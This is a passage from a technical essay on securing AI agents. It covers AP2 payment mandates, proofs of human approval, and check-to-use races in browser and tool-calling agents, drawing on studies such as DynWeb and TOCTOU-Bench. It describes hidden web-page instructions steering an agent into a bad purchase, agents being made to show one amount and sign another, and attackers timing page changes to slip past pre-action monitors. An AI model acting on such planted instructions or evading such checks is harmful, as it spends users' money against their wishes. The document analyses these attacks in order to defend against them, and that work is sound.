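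If the shop has raised its price in the meantime, the new checkout *J′* has a different digest. AP2 requires the merchant to compare the mandate's digest with that of the latest checkout, so the merchant must refuse the old mandate, and the bookkeeper has to approve the new price. The mandate would also fail if the shop changed only the goods, whereas the code under Article 5 would not.

As with JSON Web Signature, the digest covers the encoded string exactly as the merchant signed it, so nobody has to put the checkout into canonical form.

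The display is again the weak point. In one of AP2's sample requests, the agent sends the trusted surface two objects. One contains the text for the confirmation screen, including "USD 150.00", and the other contains the mandates for signature, with an amount of 15000 cents. The amounts match in the sample, but the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker, and a manipulated agent could put 150 dollars on the screen and 1,500 in the mandate. The sample is only an illustration, and in the protocol's own flow the surface displays the contents of the mandate. A surface can prevent this mismatch by building its screen from the mandate or by refusing a request in which the two objects don't match.

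### A mandate for purchases within limits

If the bookkeeper will be away, she can sign open mandates in advance, for example to buy 200 boxes of paper from Marlow Paper or one other shop for up to 5,000 euros in total. The agent later finds a basket, signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with her open ones. Each closed mandate includes a digest of the open mandate it relies on. Each open mandate names the agent's public key, so a thief who copies it can't use it without the agent's private key.

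A closed mandate from the user permits one transaction *a*, while an open mandate permits every transaction in a set *A*. Her signature on an open mandate proves only that nobody has altered the description of *A*, so someone must still check at the time of purchase whether *a* belongs to *A*. The merchant checks the basket, and the payment companies check the payment. Each of these checks is in effect a new gate that can fail in all the same ways as the first one.

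Checking the list of items also takes care, because one item can meet more than one requirement. Suppose the mandate asks for one pallet of either white or recycled paper and one pallet of white paper, and the basket contains one pallet of each. A program that counts the white pallet towards the first requirement has only recycled paper left for the second and wrongly refuses the basket. AP2 suggests a maximum-flow algorithm, which finds a valid assignment of items to requirements if one exists.

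The units are a more serious problem, because they can bring back the two readings of "48.000". The specification defines the limits of an amount range as whole numbers of cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. A program that reads this as cents enforces a limit of about one dollar, while one that reads it as dollars allows $100.50. The specification defines the limit for a total budget only as a "number", with 1000.00 as the example. If the trusted surface writes a budget of 1,000 dollars as 100000 cents and the payment company reads dollars, the agent can spend 100,000 dollars. The signature is valid under either reading. The protocol is young and these documentation flaws are easy to fix, but exact mandates are less exposed to them because the final amount has only one defined unit.

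Some limits also depend on what has already happened. A budget *B* permits a purchase of amount *x* only if

*x* + (the sum of all earlier purchases) ≤ *B*

Somebody has to keep that sum and update it in the same atomic operation as the check. Otherwise, two purchases of 4,800 euros that arrive together could both pass the check against a budget of 5,000 euros.

The agent can still make a bad purchase within the limits. A hidden instruction on a web page could make it pay 4,999 euros for paper that the other shop sells for 4,000, and the payment would pass every check. AP2 is designed only to limit the damage from such instructions, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent them. If a merchant is unsure whether an order fits the mandate, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact basket.

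### Expiry and single use

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The sample open mandates in its documentation last an hour, but a mandate to buy concert tickets when they go on sale might need to last weeks. The expiry field is optional, and the sample closed mandates have a creation time but no expiry time.

AP2's single-use protection is weaker than that of Article 5, under which the bank accepts each code only once. The sample closed mandates contain a nonce, so a recipient that tracks nonces can reject a copy. But the agent can sign a second closed mandate, with a new nonce, under the same open one. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has received a signed receipt rejecting the first. The agent's software has to obey that rule. Payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

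AP2 suggests putting deterministic code between the language model and the signing key, so that the model can't sign a second mandate by itself. (One passage assigns this job to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", presumably by mistake, since that portion is the language model.) The code protects against a manipulated model but not against an intruder who has stolen the key. The credential provider could stop both attacks, because it receives each payment mandate before it issues a token and could mark the open mandate as used in the same step. A merchant can't do this alone, since it doesn't see what the agent buys elsewhere. The specification would be safer if it required the payment side to do this whenever a mandate permits only one purchase.

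### A person's presence and a person's approval

A bank's app and a trusted surface both ask for a fingerprint or a face, so it is easy to confuse evidence about the person with evidence about the decision. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais distinguishes what different checks show. A touch on a security key shows that somebody was there. A PIN or a matching fingerprint points to the enrolled user. A liveness test, which looks for signs that a camera is filming a living person, makes it less likely that the image is a recording. None of these shows what the person agreed to. Gervais cites guidelines from the US standards institute NIST, under which a face in front of a camera doesn't even prove that the person meant to log in, so the system must also ask for something like a button press.

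In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky gives the example of an employee who approves an agent's machinery order with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and shipping address. The scan still proves that the right employee was present, but she approved the order as it stood before the changes.

The technical difference is what the signature covers. If a security key signs only a random value *n*, the signature proves that somebody touched the key, but only the server's records link it to a particular order. If the key signs *n* together with the digest of the order, the signature no longer matches if the order changes. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico, which sells such keys, recommends signing both for high-stakes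 actions. But most security keys have no screen, so users still rely on the computer to show them what they are signing.

In September 2026 the biometrics company iProov published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS), which combines the two kinds of evidence. iProov (2026) describes it as experimental. A system that follows HAPS pauses the agent's action, shows a person exactly what the agent wants to do, obtains proof that the person is present and approves, and verifies that proof before it releases the action. HAPS doesn't prescribe how to prove presence, so a face scan is only one option.

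iProov has since launched a service that follows the specification. After a face scan, it issues a signed credential that works once and only for that exact action. If the amount or destination of a payment changes, the credential no longer matches and the system blocks the payment, according to iProov. The company also argues that its face scan protects against impersonation because agents "will never have faces". That is a poor argument, since a program can generate a convincing video of somebody else's face. The match between the credential and the action doesn't depend on it, though, and would work as well with a different proof of presence.

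Several other proposals from 2026 have a similar structure:

- HARP, a draft specification, canonicalises and hashes the proposed action and ties a signed approval or denial to the result. A local program, the enforcer, checks the decision before anything runs.
- Schrock, in an individual draft submitted to the IETF, defines how other formats can refer to evidence of a named person's approval. The record contains the action's digest and each approver's own signature, and it can require several different people. If the evidence is missing, the check fails.
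- x401, from the identity company Proof, lets a website demand evidence before it accepts an agent's request. A hardware-protected key signs a link between the person's verified identity and the terms they approved, as reported in Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*.

All of these can show that a particular person's key approved a particular digest. Whether the person understood the action depends on what the screen showed, and one false screen can deceive several approvers, as it did at Bybit. Gervais recommends that the approval screen use the same structured description that the executor will enforce, so that the agent can't describe one action and submit another. A separate device can add protection. Foundation, a hardware wallet maker, has built an x401 app that displays the action and its expiry time on the device and asks for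 identity and payment approvals separately. So far the app runs against a simulator.

### When approvals become a habit

The usual objection to exact approval is that people stop reading when they have to approve everything. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", and iProov cites approval fatigue as a reason not to use HAPS for everything. The objection is plausible, but these are warnings from companies that build such systems, not measurements. Tsipursky proposes a test that could measure the effect by having an agent present a convincing purchase, quietly altering one of its terms, and counting how many employees notice. Repeating the test with five and then fifty approvals a day would show how quickly attention declines.

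The usual reply is to reserve exact approval for high-stakes decisions. AWS, iProov and Yubico's product manager all recommend some version of this. The company could let its agent buy office supplies under an open mandate and require the bookkeeper to approve the exact payment when it exceeds 1,000 euros. She would then see few enough requests to read each one.

The hard part is then deciding which actions count as high-stakes. A manipulated agent could send 48 payments of 1,000 euros without asking her. A total budget of 5,000 euros would stop it after the fifth. An action can also be high-stakes without moving any money. Changing Marlow Paper's account number in the supplier list redirects every later payment, so the company should require exact approval for that change too.

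## Browser and tool-using agents: pages and records that change during planning

A payment approval can cover the amount and the payee because both appear in the request. Many AI agents, however, act through web pages made for people, and their requests may contain neither. Suppose an agent is buying a plane ticket. It takes a screenshot of the airline's page, finds the "Buy" button and proposes this action:

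```
{"action":"click","x":640,"y":412}
```

The canonical form of this click and its digest stay the same even if the page changes. If an advertisement loads and pushes the button down, the agent clicks on the advertisement, and an executor that compares digests still finds a match. The match shows that the agent clicked where it had proposed to click, but not what was there at the time.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal condition for this flaw. Let *s*꜀ be the state of the page when the agent observes it and *s*ᵤ its state when the agent acts. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The flaw occurs when

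*s*꜀ ≠ *s*ᵤ and Bind(*a*, *s*꜀) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*ᵤ)

A clock ticking in the corner of the page does no harm, because the agent's planned click still lands on the same element. A page change becomes dangerous when it makes the same click land on something else. Screen coordinates are as unreliable a reference as a file path, because somebody else controls what they point to. An agent can instead select an element in the page's internal structure, which is closer to holding an open file descriptor.

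The window is long because the model takes time to reason, typically 5 to 15 seconds per step according to Jiang and colleagues. A person would usually see the advertisement appear and move the mouse, but the agent works from its old screenshot.

### Ten agents on changing pages

To measure the problem, Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb. It has nine synthetic pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real sites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets. The changes are of three types:

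- Layout: a subscription box covers a link, a carousel of advertisements rotates, or a late advertisement displaces an item.
- Data: a price, a bid or the remaining stock changes while the page looks much the same.
- Expiry: a one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out programs) times out before the agent submits it.

Of the ten open-source agents tested, seven failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, resisted all five layout changes but failed every data and expiry case. These three select page elements, so if an element moves, the click follows it, and if the element disappears, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. Midscene also reads the page's structure, but it clicks on coordinates and failed all 14 cases. How an agent acts therefore matters more for layout changes than how it observes the page.

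An agent can select the right element and still take the wrong action if the data changes. In one DynWeb case, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most 600 dollars. The page shows 500 dollars, but the price rises to 700 while the agent is planning. The agent then clicks the correct button and buys a ticket that exceeds the user's limit.

Some of the other failures are less worrying. In two of the seven data cases, the agent has to report a share price or the price of Bitcoin. These prices change every few seconds, so a person reading them out could also be slightly late. In the expiry cases, the server rejects the old code, so no wrong action takes place, but a slow agent could keep requesting new codes and never log in.

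### Checking the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, watches the page while the model plans. It uses two functions that browsers already provide. MutationObserver reports changes to the page's elements, attributes and text, and ResizeObserver reports changes in the size of elements. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent captures the page, and the monitor attaches both observers.
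2. The model plans the next action while the observers record changes.
3. Immediately before the action, the monitor inspects the records.
4. If there are none, it detaches the observers and lets the action run.
5. If there are any, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

The monitor ignores cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour. It must start before the agent captures the page, or it would miss any changes between the capture and the start of monitoring.

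They added this defence, pre-execution validation, to a sample agent from OpenAI. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without the defence, the agent failed all 14 cases, and a warning in its instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. With the defence, it failed none. The validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

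That result covers only wrong actions, so an agent that cancelled everything would also have had no failures. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many tasks the protected agent completed or how often it stopped unnecessarily. They acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can trigger the monitor. An agent that takes ten seconds to plan might never click anything on a page that refreshes an advertisement every five seconds.

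The monitor can also miss changes. It detects changes inside an embedded frame only if the frame comes from the same site as the page, and advertisements often come from other sites. ResizeObserver reports changes in an element's size but not its position, so if an element moves without changing size, the monitor detects the move only if MutationObserver records its cause.

### The last hundred milliseconds

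Even if the monitor sees every change, about 0.13 seconds remain between its last inspection and the click. Jiang and colleagues estimate an attacker's chances with a simple model. Suppose planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the attacker schedules one change in advance. If the remaining window lasts *w* seconds, the attacker's best chance of hitting it is

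*p* = *w* / (*b* − *a*)

Jiang and colleagues measured planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 per cent, which is about 26 successes in 1,000 trials. An attacker who always made the change after 13 seconds succeeded twice, and one who chose a random moment succeeded three times. Jiang and colleagues note that real delays deviate from the model, but they don't explain why the results were about ten times lower than predicted.

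Both attackers had to guess when the agent would act. The early estimates for repeated file checks also assumed attackers who mostly guessed, and those defences failed when attackers learned to slow the program down and detect what it was doing. A hostile page may be able to do something similar, because it runs its own scripts in the same browser as the check. We can't infer from the measured rates of 0.2 and 0.3 per cent how often a more capable attacker would succeed.

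Only the browser can close this gap completely. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser call that carries an action together with a precondition, such as the target element's identity, its position or a digest of its attributes. The browser would click only if the precondition still held. Otherwise it would return an error so that the agent could look again. A digest would then be useful because it would cover the target element as well as the click. They also suggest a call that briefly freezes part of the page. Neither call is yet a general feature of the web.

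Another option is to ask a model after each click whether the outcome matches the intention. This adds a model call to every step, and the model can be wrong. The check can help an agent recover from opening the wrong page, but it runs too late to stop the agent from buying a 700-dollar ticket.

### Changes that a screenshot misses

Agents that control a whole desktop can't rely on a monitor inside one web page. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the time between screenshot and click for an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten tasks, the time averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

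Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click, compares it with the first around the target and across the whole screen, and checks for new windows. This took less than 0.1 seconds and stopped all 180 attacks that changed what was on the screen. But it caught almost none of the web page changes that alter what a button does without changing any pixels. Xu assumed that the attacker could already run programs in the user's desktop session, which is a much stronger position than controlling a website.

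Xu recorded no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but the trials used a quiet desktop, so they are weak evidence of how the defence would perform in ordinary browsing. The defence cancels a click if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels outside the target area have changed noticeably. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about the area of a square 64 pixels wide, so a small animated advertisement could trigger a false alarm.

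### Showing the agent the current value

More recent models still act on outdated information, even when nobody is attacking them. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks in which a value changed after the agent had seen it. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment that fitted the user's mail and calendar. The clinic moved the session to another location after the agent began booking, and the page with the correct location remained available throughout.

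Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the confirmation step gave no extra information, in two when it included a link to the page and a reminder to check the location, and in 15 when it displayed the current location. The difference between the reminder and the displayed location was statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study.

The second task was to approve an insurance claim after the policy's limit had changed. Opus 5 checked the limit again without prompting and succeeded in all ten attempts. Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten, but in nine of ten when the approval step displayed the current policy. That gain was statistically significant in the planned test but not after correction for multiple tests. Opus 5 noticed the change without prompting in this task but not in the other, so a developer can't count on even a capable model to do so.

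Displaying the value just before the agent commits lets the model re-evaluate the action, which a monitor that only cancels it does not. The value can still change between display and submission, so the receiving system needs its own check.

### When a check and an action are separate tool calls

Agents that call tools directly don't depend on page layout, but their data can still go out of date. If an agent calls one tool to look up a ticket's price and another to buy the ticket, the price can change between the calls.

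Researchers have only recently begun to study this in agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers into 17 categories in July 2026 and found only two on check-to-use flaws, the DynWeb study and Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025). The count depends on how the category is defined, since it leaves out Xu's study from three months earlier. Rashidi also points out that work on tool descriptions that change after approval has developed separately, although checking again just before use could help with both problems.

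Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench from an existing set of 97 agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. They removed tasks about hidden instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then examined each task's reference sequence of tool calls by hand and labelled the task vulnerable if one call read something that a later call relied on staying the same. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

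Such a label means a gap exists, not that anyone can exploit it. In Bishop and Dilger's terms, it establishes the programming condition but not the environmental condition.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with GPT-4o. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later, which reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They suggest the requests were too explicit to leave much choice of tools. Together with the warning in DynWeb and the reminder in the clinic task, this result suggests that wording alone does little.

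For the second defence, GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and listed the pairs of calls that could form a check and a use. A monitor then stopped any sequence that contained a listed pair. It detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14 per cent of the vulnerable sequences that the agent produced. It scored 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the agent's, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor relied only on the tool descriptions, whereas the people who labelled the sequences also considered what the user had asked for.

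The third defence, tool fusing, replaced a listed pair of calls with a single tool that performs both. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences, the window shrank from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent.

Lilienthal and Hong don't explain how only 12 per cent of runs could be vulnerable when 55 of 66 plans (83 per cent) were. The 12 per cent may count only what the monitor detected, since 14 per cent of 55 is about eight, and eight of 66 is 12 per cent. In that case, both the "before" and the "after" figure leave out most of the vulnerable runs. Either way, if the percentages refer to 66 runs, the drop from 12 to 8 per cent is about three runs.

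### Why a fused tool is not atomic

A fused ticket tool looks up the price, compares it with the limit and places the order without going back to the model between steps. Developers have to write the comparison into the tool, because the model no longer sees the price before the purchase. Skipping the model removes the slowest part of the process, but the tool still sends the airline two requests. If the airline raises the price between them, the tool buys a ticket for 700 dollars. Lilienthal and Hong call fused tools atomic, but they still measured a gap of 0.07 seconds. The purchase is atomic only if the airline's system checks the price and sells the ticket in one step.

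Fusing the check and the write protects well against accidental changes but poorly against someone who can choose when the change happens. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of protecting an agent's writes to a database. One of them, much like a fused tool, read the record, checked it and then wrote without any condition. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2 per cent of these writes were unsafe, compared with up to 66 per cent of attempts without any check. But when the researchers placed a change exactly between the check and the write, 45.5 per cent were unsafe with or without the check.

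### Sending the condition with the order

To close the gap, the agent can use a conditional write, which sends the condition along with the order. Suppose the airline's record for the ticket is at version 17 when the agent reads a price of 500 dollars. The agent can then order in one of two ways:

- "Sell me this ticket if its record is still at version 17."
- "Sell me this ticket if it costs at most 600 dollars."

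The web already supports the version check. A server can send a version tag with a page, and the client returns the tag in a header called If-Match when it requests a change. If the record has changed since then, the server refuses the request. Kubernetes, which manages software on groups of machines, and Amazon's database DynamoDB offer similar checks.

For the price ceiling, the airline's database could run a command like this:

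```
UPDATE tickets SET seats = seats - 1
WHERE id = 'FL204' AND seats > 0 AND price <= 600;
```

The database checks the row and changes it in one operation. If the price is now 700 dollars, no row meets the condition and the airline sells nothing. The airline must also charge the price that the database checked, rather than look it up again.

The two conditions respond differently to changes:

| Change before the order arrives | What the user would want | Version 17 | At most 600 dollars |
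|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises to 700 dollars | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| The price rises to 550 dollars | Buy | Refuses | Buys |
| The airline corrects a spelling mistake | Buy | Refuses | Buys |
| The flight moves to the next day | Refuse | Refuses | Buys |

A version check detects every change to the record, including harmless ones. A price ceiling allows harmless changes, but it also allows the new date because the condition doesn't include the date. The agent could add the date, along with anything else the user cares about. LeanGuard's state revisions are a compromise, since they are digests of only the state a decision depends on.

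Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, draw the same distinction with a pending refund of 80 pounds. If the refund limit falls from 100 pounds to 90, the record has a new version but the refund is still allowed, whereas a fall to 50 rules it out. In their tests, a rule that made the agent replan after every version change did so in all 84,000 cases where the change was harmless. Their own method rechecked only the conditions that the change affected and made no mistakes in 210,000 runs. But those runs repeated 15 scripted situations, and the method's own rules also determined the right answers, so the results mainly show that the program works as designed.

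Zheng and colleagues measured the trade-off on a real PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting a role. When a harmless change occurred just before the write, the version check blocked 80 per cent of the writes. A stricter check that reacted to any change in the system blocked all of them, and a condition on the relevant facts blocked none. The last result is true by definition, because a change counted as harmless if the condition still held. The proportions also depend on the researchers' chosen mix of changes, so they don't predict how often a version check would block writes unnecessarily elsewhere.

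Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval. With only the conditions as a guard, the database carried out the unsafe write every time. The version check stopped the three dangers that changed the record itself but missed the two that changed a different table.

### Who supplies the version number

The software around the model should supply the version number, which it can record when it reads the data. Zheng and colleagues also tested a check that used the number the model had written in its proposal. With that check, 4.9 per cent of all decisions across three small models led to an unsafe write, compared with none when the software kept the number.

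The errors came from models miscopying the version number. In 43.7 per cent of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different version from the one it had seen. Suppose a model reads the ticket at version 17 but writes 18. If the price then rises to 700 dollars, the record moves to version 18, the numbers match and the airline sells the ticket. Models that copied the number accurately caused few or no such errors, but keeping the model from handling the number at all adds almost no overhead.

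### Conditions that one system can't check

A condition on one row doesn't protect against changes elsewhere, even in the same database. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent was supposed to delete a file only if nothing referred to it, while another program was adding a reference to it. Even with the check for references inside the delete command, the deletion was unsafe in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped, because the command used a snapshot taken before the new reference was visible. The problem disappeared when both programs had to lock the file's record first and the agent checked for references only after it had the lock.

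Locks of this kind don't work across organisations. The airline can check that the ticket costs at most 600 dollars, because the order contains that number, but it can't check whether the customer's travel budget still has 600 dollars in it. Lyu and colleagues point out that a condition on the target system doesn't close this kind of gap, and mention reservations as one remedy. The company could set aside 600 dollars before the agent orders and release whatever the agent doesn't spend. Nobody else could use the money in the meantime, so the airline wouldn't need to know about the budget.

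Whoever runs the receiving system must also be honest. In DynWeb's threat model, the attacker owns the website, and a dishonest seller can accept an order with a 600-dollar ceiling and charge 700 dollars. The limit then has to go to whoever releases the money, as in AP2's open payment mandate, so that an honest payment company can refuse to pay 700 dollars whatever price the seller's page shows.

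### What the agent does after a refusal

Agents often retry a write that the database has refused. Zheng and colleagues tested how four small models responded when the database blocked an action that was no longer safe, giving each model four different messages about the same blocked actions. When the message said only that the version had changed and included data that might be out of date, the models retried the same action in 48.2 per cent of cases. With current data, they retried in 26.6 per cent. The rate fell to 5.2 per cent when the message also said that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6 per cent when it named the condition and gave the current value.

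An error message with only "version conflict" is especially risky if the software responds by fetching the new version number and resending the same order, because the second order then passes the version check at 700 dollars. The airline should reply that the price is above the limit and give the current price, and the software should keep the 600-dollar ceiling in every new attempt.
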